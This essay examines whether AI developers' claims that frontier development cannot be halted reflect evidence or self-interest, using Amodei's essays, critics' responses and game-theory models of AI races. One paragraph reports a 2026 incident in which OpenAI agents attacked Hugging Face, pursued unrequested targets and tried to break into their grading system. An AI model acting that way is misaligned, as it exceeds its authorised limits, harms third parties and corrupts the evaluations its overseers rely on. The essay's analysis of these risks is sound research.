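# Whether AI developers' claims that frontier development cannot be halted reflect evidence or their own incentives

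## What the developers claim and what their critics charge

Frontier AI development means training AI models intended to be more capable than any that exist. A handful of companies do this, including Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. Leaders of these companies have warned for years that the technology could do catastrophic harm, and people who take the warnings seriously have asked why the companies do not stop. The companies usually answer that they can't, because rivals would continue and nobody could enforce an agreement against them. Critics respond that the developers assert this more than they argue for it, and that the claim serves their financial interests and eases their consciences.

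The dispute is about whether the claim that frontier development cannot be halted is true, and why developers believe it or say it. Evidence on one question often settles nothing about the other.

This section defines its terms first because much of the public argument shifts between them. A halt stops frontier training, either indefinitely or until a stated condition is met. A pause is a halt with an expected end. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. A halt is unilateral if one developer or country stops while others remain free to continue, and coordinated if several stop together under an agreement or law.

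### What the developers have said

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has stated the claim at some length and publicly revised parts of it, so his position is the easiest to trace over time. According to ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* (2026), in 2024 he called pausing the "most extreme" version of an "extreme position". In his January 2026 essay on AI risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He left room for what he called a slight moderation, in which democratic countries would deny chips and chip-making equipment to authoritarian states and use part of the resulting lead of a few years to build more carefully.

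By June the company's language had become less absolute. In a post on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. That month Amodei also published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on government, which opens by comparing political institutions to a tree-creature from Tolkien that takes a whole day to say hello.

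The larger change came on 12 September, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. He specified that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) said he still thought that stopping or pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model.

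"Continue" is accurate about stopping. It passes over the other half of the January sentence, which had ruled out substantial slowing too.

The other executives have said less. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied in September that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that Amodei's essay pointed in the right direction but the details needed work (The Indian Express, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, 2026). Neither mentioned stopping. In a June post, Altman and a colleague looked forward to an international body that could slow frontier development when needed, and restated OpenAI's aim of building an automated AI researcher.

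Unlike Amodei and Altman, Musk signed the 2023 open letter that asked all AI companies to pause for six months. In September 2026 he posted "Dario is right". He then added, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026), that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would slow the release of models but not frontier development. A second Outlook India article, *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026), noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed Amodei's full plan.

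### Four claims under one phrase

"We can't stop" can mean at least four things:

- A unilateral halt is futile. If we do not build it, someone else will, so our stopping changes nothing. (This is the replacement argument.)
- Companies cannot coordinate a halt among themselves.
- States cannot agree on a halt, or cannot enforce one.
- A halt would be undesirable even if it were possible.

A person can hold one of these claims without holding the others. Someone who thinks a unilateral halt would be futile has, if anything, a reason to want a coordinated one. Someone who thinks companies cannot coordinate may still think a government could order all of them to stop. Someone who thinks a halt is undesirable has little reason to look hard for ways to make it feasible, which may affect whether they come to believe it is infeasible.

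In January Amodei asserted that a unilateral halt is futile and that states cannot enforce a general one. He granted for the sake of argument that every company in the democracies might stop, by agreement or by law, but said that this would not help. In September he proposed that those companies coordinate on limits to the rate of progress, while warning that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. So the best-known advocate of the view that a halt is "untenable" does not claim that companies cannot coordinate on speed, at least with a government's help.

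The November sentence is harder to classify because Amodei calls a halt both infeasible and undesirable but argues mainly that it is undesirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and building safely is possible. Only the first bears on feasibility, and only if one already accepts that those states would refuse to stop. His argument that a halt is infeasible dates from January.

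Eli Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, responded to the November sentence the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He proposed pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Someone who agrees that authoritarian states must not get there first could therefore still favour a pause, provided the lead is long enough to last through the talks.

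Amodei estimates, in an Associated Press story that WPXI ran, that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He argues that because the lead is so short, even a six-week delay is a substantial concession. Lifland also thinks the lead is short, but he differs more from Amodei on how much time safety needs. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, and infers that international coordination is probably necessary.

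### The January argument, step by step

Amodei's case for "untenable" occupies one paragraph near the end of the January essay. Laid out in order, it is roughly this:

1. The recipe for powerful AI is simple: the right combination of data and computing power.
2. If one company holds back, others will get there almost as quickly.
3. If all companies in democratic countries held back, authoritarian states would go on.
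4. Those states could not be brought to stop, because AI is worth so much to them in money and arms, and because no meaningful means of enforcement exists.
5. So stopping the technology, or slowing it substantially, is untenable.

He does give evidence for the simple recipe. He cites a decade of steady gains and the scaling laws, the finding that models get predictably better as developers add computing power and training tasks, which he and his co-founders were among the first to document. This is good evidence that the recipe works but much weaker evidence that anyone can follow it, and elsewhere in the essay he writes as though many cannot. His plan for a slight moderation depends on keeping chips from authoritarian states. In one footnote he expects China to need many years to develop its own chip industry, and in another he says export controls on chips "appear to mostly just work".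 Even a simple recipe spreads less easily when it requires chips that are very hard to get.

Amodei asserts that others would follow nearly as fast but gives no evidence. Some exists outside the essay. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* (2024) recounts how he held back the first Claude in the summer of 2022, partly to avoid setting off a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Anthropic lost a great deal by waiting, but this is only one case, and it concerns the release of a finished model rather than the decision to train one. Amodei also says in the Associated Press story that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which is consistent with his claim.

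But Amodei himself, writing about Anthropic's strategy in November, conceded that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If a leader speeds everyone up, its stopping would presumably slow everyone down somewhat. His wider theory, the "race to the top", is that pressure from recruits and customers leads rivals to copy Anthropic's safety practices. He could fairly answer that rivals can copy a safety practice at little expense, while copying a halt would ruin them. Still, a person who holds that theory cannot also hold the replacement argument in its pure form, which is that one developer's halt would change nothing.

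The claim that authoritarian states would keep going is also unsupported where it appears. *2028*, a paper Anthropic published in May 2026, starts from the premise that the United States and its allies need to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, because powerful AI could serve repression and shift the balance of power. Those are reasons to want the lead, but they do not show that Beijing would refuse a deal.

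On enforcement, Amodei says, "I don't see how we could possibly convince them to stop". He cites how much there is to gain and the lack of "any meaningful enforcement mechanism", but the lack of a mechanism today does not show that nobody could build one. His denial is also too strong, because the export controls he praises are already a partial enforcement mechanism. They restrain a state without its consent, though they fall well short of a ban because they cannot switch off the chips it already owns.

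Even if all four premises are true, they show only that a halt by the democracies would not be universal and might not last. It could still gain time. If rivals are six to twelve months behind, a halt would delay the next advance by at least part of that, and possibly by more, since followers would have to push the frontier forward themselves with fewer chips. Whether the delay would be worth handing the lead to an authoritarian state is a serious question, and Amodei's answer may be right, but the question is about whether a halt is desirable, and the word "untenable" makes it sound like one about whether a halt is possible.

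Amodei supports another part of his case with observed events. Anthropic had argued for chip controls and modest regulation, and American policymakers had largely rejected even those, which Amodei attributes to the trillions of dollars a year at stake. He calls this "the trap". The rejection is evidence about political will in the years up to 2026, which can change, unlike a physical limit, and which the companies help to form. Quartz read the essay partly as a positioning statement by a participant in the race it described.

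### The charge against the speakers

Taken together, the better critics charge that the people who say a halt is impossible would lose the most from one. These people, the critics say, state their decisive premises without arguing for them, propose forms of restraint that leave their own position intact, and tell worried audiences and investors different things. No single critic makes all of these charges, and the critics disagree about whether anyone is lying.

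Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing the manifestos of technology executives, accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". As evidence, he says that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering, that the September proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise them whenever they got in its way. He also denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable. Karpf explains how a sincere person's judgement can be swayed, but he is criticising the September plan for self-regulation and does not work through the January argument about rivals and enforcement.

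In Lawfare, Kevin Frazier made a milder version of the point about the January essay, noting that Amodei's stake in the industry may alter his analysis, directly or indirectly.

ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, made the harsher accusation in June that Anthropic and OpenAI are vague on purpose. It wrote that they signal concern to people who fear the technology and acceleration to investors and enthusiasts, without committing themselves to anything. One of its examples was a CNN interview with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to ControlAI, when Clark was asked whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow or pause, he "opened bluntly" by saying that the company had built amazingly powerful technology and would keep building it.

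A commenter who had gone back to the interview replied that ControlAI had cut the answer short. Clark went on to compare AI development to a car in which "all I have is a gas pedal — I don't have a brake pedal", and said the companies and the world might at some point want the option of slowing down. The commenter also pointed out that Anthropic had made a definite promise in its June post to convene discussions on coordination and publish the results, but admitted that this was far weaker than a promise to pause. Clark told a television audience roughly what Anthropic had said in writing, so the interview doesn't support ControlAI's accusation, though the accusation could still be true. OpenAI's record on regulation is better evidence for it. ControlAI says that Altman urged Congress to regulate AI in 2023, that by 2025 the company was warning that regulation would reduce America's advantage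 over China, and that in spring 2026 it endorsed state legislation in Illinois. But a company that had changed its mind twice would have much the same record as one that told each audience what it wanted to hear.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, took Amodei's January essay as a flat statement that others will go ahead regardless. In December, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, and that he has to take this position to justify Anthropic's strategy. This later criticism targets the belief that careful building is safe, rather than the belief that stopping is infeasible. But in November Amodei gave the safety of careful building as one of his reasons for calling a halt undesirable, so the criticism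 also bears indirectly on his claim about halting development.

Critics also see self-interest in calls to slow down. In June, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, stressed that the company had reportedly filed for its share offering only days before, though Anthropic was not quite calling for a pause. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, found in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026) that readings of the September essay ranged from a marketing ploy to a proposal that was far too weak. If the profit motive explains "we cannot stop" and "we should slow down" equally well, it explains neither until someone says in advance which statements it would rule out.

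### A belief's truth and its cause

A landlord who says that a rent freeze would reduce the supply of housing profits if people believe him, but his profits have no bearing on whether it would. The same holds for AI developers. If Chinese companies would carry on through an American halt, they would do so whether or not Amodei owns shares in Anthropic. Showing that he gains from the belief is a reason to check the premises instead of taking his word for them, but not a reason to think they are false.

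Sincerity does not settle the question either, because motivated reasoning need not involve lying. It means reaching a belief partly because it suits one's interests, often without noticing. A person who would welcome a conclusion can stop checking once the argument for it looks good enough, but keep checking when the argument goes the other way. Karpf's description of Amodei fits this pattern, and perhaps the January essay does too. In it, Amodei faults the pessimists for mistaking "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof, and says that clean-sounding stories about AI often turn out wrong. Yet his own case that nobody can stop is largely a conceptual argument about the incentives of companies and states, and he does not treat it with the same suspicion. One example proves little, but motivated reasoning tends to produce uneven standards of this kind.

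Each possible explanation predicts different behavior. If developers believe the claim because of the evidence, their confidence should change as the facts about rivals or verification change. They should also be able to say what would change their minds, and welcome serious attempts to find out whether a halt is enforceable. If they are sincere but biased, their private documents should match their public statements, but their conclusion should stay the same even as their reasons for it change. If they don't believe the claim and make it for effect, their private documents should differ from their public statements, and what they say should vary with the audience.

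Amodei's reasons have changed. Looking back in September, he said that a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling dangerous ones, so the extra time would have been of little use. In January 2026 he cited rivals and the difficulty of enforcement. By November he cited authoritarian states, the benefits of AI, and the possibility of building it safely. These changes could reflect bias, or he could have several good reasons and mention whichever is most relevant. The models really were much weaker in 2023.

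Taken at face value, Amodei's promise to stop is a test he has set himself, which counts in his favour. But the trigger is Anthropic's own belief about whether AI can be built safely, and its interests put more pressure on that belief than on any other. The promise is also hard to reconcile with the replacement argument, which holds that one company's stopping changes nothing because others would build AI regardless. Either Amodei thinks a halt by a leading company would have some effect, or he thinks a company should refuse to do certain things whatever its rivals do. Both positions are respectable, but on either of them "others would build it anyway" is no longer a sufficient answer to someone who thinks the danger is already too great.

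### Did evidence move Amodei between January and September?

Amodei says it did, and points to two developments. The first, he wrote, was that since roughly the summer AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm that was more capable but no better behaved could take over much of the internet.

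One reason to take him at his word is that he had said beforehand what would change his mind. In January he wrote that much stronger action might eventually be justified, but would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". The Hugging Face attack fits that description fairly well. There is also some outside evidence for the speed-up. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation. It estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

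The speed-up should have surprised him less than the attack, though, because he had already written in January that the loop of AI building AI had started and would accelerate rapidly within months. Seeing his prediction come true gave him reason to be more confident, but not to change his policy much, unless the policy had been inconsistent with the prediction from the start. Anthropic also said in June, before the Hugging Face attack, that it wanted the option to pause, so the attack cannot explain the whole change in position.

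The change was also smaller in some ways than it looked. In September, Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" to work on alignment, meaning getting models to behave as people intend. In January, he had already proposed a slight moderation to gain a buffer of a few years. But he also thought then that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, so another year or two would double the wait, a substantial slowing by most people's standards. His means changed more clearly. In January, the slowing had to fit within a lead won by export controls. In September, he kept the controls and added limits agreed among companies, and talks with the authoritarian governments that he had not seen how to persuade.

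Neither of his two reasons bears on that last addition. Faster progress and a misbehaving swarm are evidence that going slowly is worth more than he had thought. They say nothing about whether a rival company would hold back, or whether anyone could check that Beijing was keeping a promise, and those were the grounds on which he had called substantial slowing untenable. (One could argue that a shared fright makes rivals readier to agree, but that is not among the things he says convinced him.)

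Commercial interest could also explain the proposal to slow the race. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei, its chief executive, made the proposal, and a slower race suits whoever is in front. This would explain the September essay about as well as Amodei's own account does. It is a weaker explanation for a delay that Anthropic imposed on itself alone, unless that delay was too small to matter. Lifland's modelling suggests it was, with a median estimate that it would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was equally unimpressed by another of the November offers, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. He had already compared the September plan to slowing a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic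 is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) concluded that he had overestimated how much the car would slow.

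## What game theory says about whether rivals can stop

According to the replacement argument, a developer's rivals will still have an incentive to carry on, whatever that developer does. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to check this. A game consists of a list of players, each player's options, and a number, called a payoff, for how much each player values each combination of choices. A combination is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if no player could do better by changing only their own choice.

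People who say that nobody can stop usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. The police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a shorter sentence for informing on the other. Each suspect does better by informing, whatever the other does, so game theorists call informing a dominant strategy. Both suspects therefore inform, and both serve longer than if they had both kept quiet. If frontier development works like this, developers will keep racing even though they would all prefer that everyone stopped. An unenforced promise to stop would not help, because each developer would gain by breaking it.

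The stag hunt, also known as the assurance game, differs in that neither player is tempted to desert a partner who cooperates. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, while a hunter alone can catch only a hare. Each would rather hunt the stag if the other does too, and chase a hare if the other doesn't, so the outcome is stable whether both hunt the stag or both chase hares. To hunt the stag together, they don't need a penalty for desertion, only good enough reason to think the other will help.

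A prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt differ in what a player would do if the rival had already stopped. Public discussion tends to overlook this difference. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies urged Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. Axios called the labs' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, while any lab or country that slows alone risks defeat. Both conditions also hold in a stag hunt. The petition doesn't show which game the labs are in either, since players in both would welcome an enforced agreement.

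### The same race under three beliefs about risk

An example with invented numbers shows how little it takes to move from one game to the other. Two developers each choose whether to race or stop. If only one races, it wins and gets 10 while the other gets 0. If both stop, each gets 6. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so the prize is worth 5 to each on average. A catastrophe costs each of them 90, on top of whatever else they get. Its probability is *q* if one developer races and *p* if both do. The payoffs are then:

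- both stop: 6 each
- race while the other stops: 10 − 90*q*
- stop while the other races: 0 − 90*q*
- both race: 5 − 90*p* each

| *q* | *p* | Both stop | Race alone | Stop alone | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 6 | 10 − 1.8 = 8.2 | 0 − 1.8 = −1.8 | 5 − 2.7 = 2.3 | Racing dominates (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 6 | 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 | 0 − 4.5 = −4.5 | 5 − 7.2 = −2.2 | "All race" and "all stop" are both stable (stag hunt) |
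| 0.05 | 0.15 | 6 | 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 | 0 − 4.5 = −4.5 | 5 − 13.5 = −8.5 | Stopping dominates |

At the lowest risks, a developer does better to race whether its rival has stopped (8.2 versus 6) or is still racing (2.3 versus −1.8). With *q* at 0.05 and *p* at 0.08, it does better to stop if its rival has stopped (6 versus 5.5), but to race if its rival is racing. If *p* rises to 0.15, racing is worse in both situations. The prize and the rivalry are the same in every row and only the players' beliefs about risk differ, so knowing that developers are competing isn't enough to determine which game they are in.

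If its rival has stopped, a developer does better by racing only when *q* is below about 4.4%. If its rival is racing, it does better by racing too only when *p* exceeds *q* by less than about 5.6 percentage points, whatever the total risk. Suppose a developer believes that a rival racing alone brings a 20% risk, and that joining in would raise it to 22%. Stopping is then worth −18 and racing −14.8, so it races. This is the replacement argument, and it is sound. But it doesn't justify breaking an agreement to halt, because the same developer would get 6 if both stopped and −8 if it raced alone.

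A stag hunt can still be a hard place to cooperate. In the middle row of the table, a developer should stop only if it is more than 82% sure that its rival will, because stopping alone costs more than racing needlessly. (If *r* is the chance that the rival stops, stopping is worth 6*r* − 4.5(1 − *r*) and racing 5.5*r* − 2.2(1 − *r*), and the two are equal when *r* is about 0.82.)

Setting the payoff for defeat at −50 instead of 0 represents the fear of losing to an authoritarian state. The developer now has to be 98% sure that its rival will stop before it stops too. In the bottom row, where stopping used to dominate, racing becomes the best reply to a racing rival. But the payoff for losing doesn't affect the choice between racing and stopping when the rival has stopped, because the developer won't lose in that case. Fear of a Chinese victory, however great, therefore cannot by itself create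 a prisoner's dilemma in this example. It does make assurance much more valuable, so it matters a great deal whether anyone could detect cheating, which is a question about engineering and inspection.

### How competition wears away caution

The example takes the risks as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and much-cited model that derives them from competition. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

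A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that reduces its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. But with *n* teams, the reduction also adds risk in the one case in *n* that the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives a stable safety level of μ/(*en*), or full safety if that figure is 1 or more. Safety therefore falls as enmity grows and as teams join. It rises with μ, because when capability varies a lot, a small reduction in safety is less likely to change the winner.

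For five teams at full enmity (*e* = 1) and with μ = 2, the formula gives a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers that to 20%. If one team instead drops out and the other four carry on at full enmity, the chance falls from 60% to 50%, so one developer's departure reduces the risk even when the rest keep racing. But the team that leaves sees no value in a rival's success, so it gives up its only chance of a result it wants.

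The authors were surprised to find that the risk is lowest when teams know the least. With two bitter enemies and μ still at 2, their formulas give no risk when neither team knows either team's capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both. With full information, the leading team always wins and takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is very little if the runner-up is close behind. Teams that don't know how close the race is can't adjust their precautions this way.

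Frontier developers are nearer to the full-information case. They publish benchmark scores, and Amodei's estimates of their leads suggest that they have a fair idea of who is close behind. Inspections would not necessarily make things worse, because the danger comes from knowing who is ahead, which is different from knowing that a rival has kept a promise to stop. An inspector might well learn both, however. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

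Teams in this model can choose how carefully to build but not whether to build, so it is more useful for understanding pacing than a halt. It also assumes that a careful enough team can make its AI perfectly safe, and that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's success. The paper mentions a hatred so strong that a team would prefer disaster to defeat, but leaves it out of the model. It does not cover the case where disaster is many times worse than defeat, which is how people who worry about extinction see it.

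### Does racing defeat itself?

People who want the United States to race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, generally assume that whoever builds it first will gain a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that these same assumptions make racing a terrible choice.

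The argument begins with the risk of war. An AI project that gave a country a decisive advantage over a nuclear power would have to undermine that power's ability to retaliate. A government that saw a rival's project nearing completion would therefore have reason to attack its data centres or chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the conflict limited. The country could avoid an attack only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, if it could hide an enormous project, or if its rivals thought they might win the race themselves. The argument rules out the first possibility by assuming that governments are informed. Secrecy is unlikely at that scale, and if rivals think they might win, the country is in a race it could well lose.

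A system able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if that country lost control of it. The military advantage would be decisive only if capabilities advanced very fast, which is also when control would be hardest. Even a system that stayed under control would give its controllers so much domestic power that democratic checks might not survive. Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma (another name for the stag hunt), in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the others to.

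The argument is clever, and it seriously weakens the position of anyone confident in the premises. Its weakness is that the paper expressly takes no position on how likely loss of control is, and the severity of a disaster is not enough to change the game. In the top row of the example, the loss from catastrophe is nine times the winner's gain, and racing is still the dominant strategy.

The danger of war is also open to doubt. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also dislike racing but find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They suggest that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. They add that a visible leap in a rival's AI could change this, and that the United States did risk nuclear war over Cuba. Still,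 if governments are slow to see the danger, they aren't as well informed as the trust dilemma requires.

A further difficulty is that Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, as the Manhattan Project was, whereas frontier companies have so far sold each new model while developing the next. A company can race for customers without believing in a decisive military advantage, and a critique that assumes this belief does not apply to such a company.

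Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a broader case. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work. The authors start with payoffs that form a prisoner's dilemma and revise them as their argument proceeds:

| Stage of the argument | Race alone | Neither races | Both race | Hold back alone |
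|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the gains from cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The risks include AI takeover, misuse, preventive war, cascading social breakdown and a gradual loss of human influence. Technical safety work could address only some of these. The others require laws, treaties and institutional changes, all of which take time that a race uses up. Developers often say that safety research needs frontier models to study. According to the paper, however, much of that research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, and there is little point in learning that a model is dangerous if nobody is able to stop development.

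They doubt that any single advance would give the winner dominance. A country might need to be far ahead to dominate, and rivals could prevent that by stealing models or sabotaging data centres.

The arguments about risk are persuasive, but the table does not quite show that they turn the race into a stag hunt. In its third row, racing still does at least as well as holding back whatever the rival does. Both choices score 3 if the rival holds back, and racing scores 1 against 0 if the rival races. The stag hunt therefore depends on the last revision, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would reduce the risks. Rivals would get those gains only from a working agreement, with monitoring and shared safety research, and not from each happening to hold back. Whether such an agreement can work is the question in dispute.

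The paper could have arrived at a stag hunt more simply. It applies the risks of racing only to the outcome in which both sides race, but a country racing alone would also be cutting corners. If that lowered its payoff from 4 to anything below 3, the second row would already be a stag hunt. The paper also takes no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its opponent would race no matter what. It treats that certainty as unrealistic, partly because one side's racing helps persuade the other to race. That may be right, but Amodei described this very case in January.

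### A moratorium from self-interest

In a May preprint, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) tried to work out how bad a catastrophe would have to be before selfish states chose to pause. Their model has two states, a front-runner and a laggard. A state that races brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses brings none. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* measures how much the winner takes. A catastrophe is a loss of *C*, which can be far greater than 1. This is the main difference from the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

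Each state will keep to a mutual pause if

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × *P* − 1

where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), *P* is its rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and σ measures how unpredictable the contest is. A second formula gives the higher cost at which a state would pause even if its rival kept racing.

For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9. If catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race (Preemption). If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). Between the two thresholds, the game is a stag hunt (Trust). Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then gives a less certain advantage.

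The remaining possibility, Subversion, arises when the states are unequal. If the front-runner has a lead of 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 a rival gains by racing, it does best to pause whatever the laggard does once the harm from catastrophe reaches about 1.4 times the value of the prize. The laggard keeps racing against a paused leader until the harm reaches about 3.6 times that value. This is a problem for anyone who thinks the United States is clearly ahead, because in that range the leader's willingness to stop would not lead the follower to stop. In this model, the January argument makes China the laggard, but whether Beijing sees itself as racing at all has to be judged from its conduct.

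These thresholds are low if catastrophe means extinction, and Roussel and colleagues show that a moratorium need not go against a state's interests. But their model assumes that when both states pause, one of them still goes on to win, with no risk of catastrophe. When only one pauses, it still has some chance of beating the racer, about 18% for evenly matched states with σ at 0.1. The model therefore describes a delay that solves the safety problem, after which somebody builds superintelligence. An indefinite halt has no winner, and neither does a halt that ends with the safety problem unsolved. Roussel and colleagues also describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, yet in their formulas one side always gets it.

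The 15% is an assumption too. The paper bases it on surveys of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% of whom gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, and acknowledges that such estimates are very uncertain. It argues that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the AI safety institutes governments later set up. This is fair evidence that people are worried, but much weaker evidence that the American and Chinese governments now put the cost of catastrophe above the relevant threshold, and the paper says that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plainer account of the paper by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, says that whether states meet the conditions today is "a separate question".

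### Worried developers and their own numbers

Roussel and colleagues note that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability, so suppose a developer puts the risk from a lone racer at 10%. With the payoffs used earlier, racing against a rival who has stopped is worth 10 − 9 = 1, and stopping is worth 6. The developer would be in a prisoner's dilemma only if it put the loss from a catastrophe at less than 40, or four times the prize. At a risk of 25%, it would have to put the loss at less than 16. Few people who take extinction seriously would put that loss at less than twice the value of winning a technology race.

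A developer that assigns a high risk to going ahead alone is probably not in a prisoner's dilemma by its own estimates. It can still race without contradicting itself if it expects others to race and thinks its own racing adds little to the danger. But it can't easily argue that everyone, itself included, would be better off cheating on a coordinated halt, and that the halt would therefore fail.

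It could reply, for example, that a world without more advanced AI is worth much less than 6 because diseases would go uncured. If a mutual halt is worth only 1, a lone racer gains by breaking it at any risk below 10%. Amodei's appeal to the benefits of AI could support this reply, but a halt would then be infeasible only because it was undesirable.

Or the developer might think the danger comes mainly from other people. Suppose it believes that it would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced alone, that its rival would have a 25% chance, and that the risk is 13% if both race. Racing is then worth more than stopping whether the rival stops (9.1 against 6) or races (−6.7 against −22.5), even though the developer regards AI as very dangerous. This seems close to Amodei's outlook, given his confidence in careful building. But the rival may believe the same thing with the names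 reversed. Both then conclude that they must race, and at most one of them is right about who is careful. This prisoner's dilemma comes from the players' opinions of themselves, so better evidence about whose precautions work could end it.

Honest disagreement about danger can also keep rivals from stopping, even if none of them is greedy or afraid of losing. Rendall and colleagues discuss this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several actors can go ahead alone, the least cautious one decides for everybody. Suppose five developers each judge independently whether a dangerous model is safe to build, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is. The chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

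The curse supports part of what the developers say, because it shows why restraint by most of them may not be enough. It also implies that a developer more confident than its equally well-informed peers should suspect that it is the one making the mistake. More hopefully, Rendall and colleagues point out that if a single state finds a way to control advanced AI and shares it, the others will probably adopt it, since no state gains from a rival losing control.

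### What assumed payoffs cannot settle

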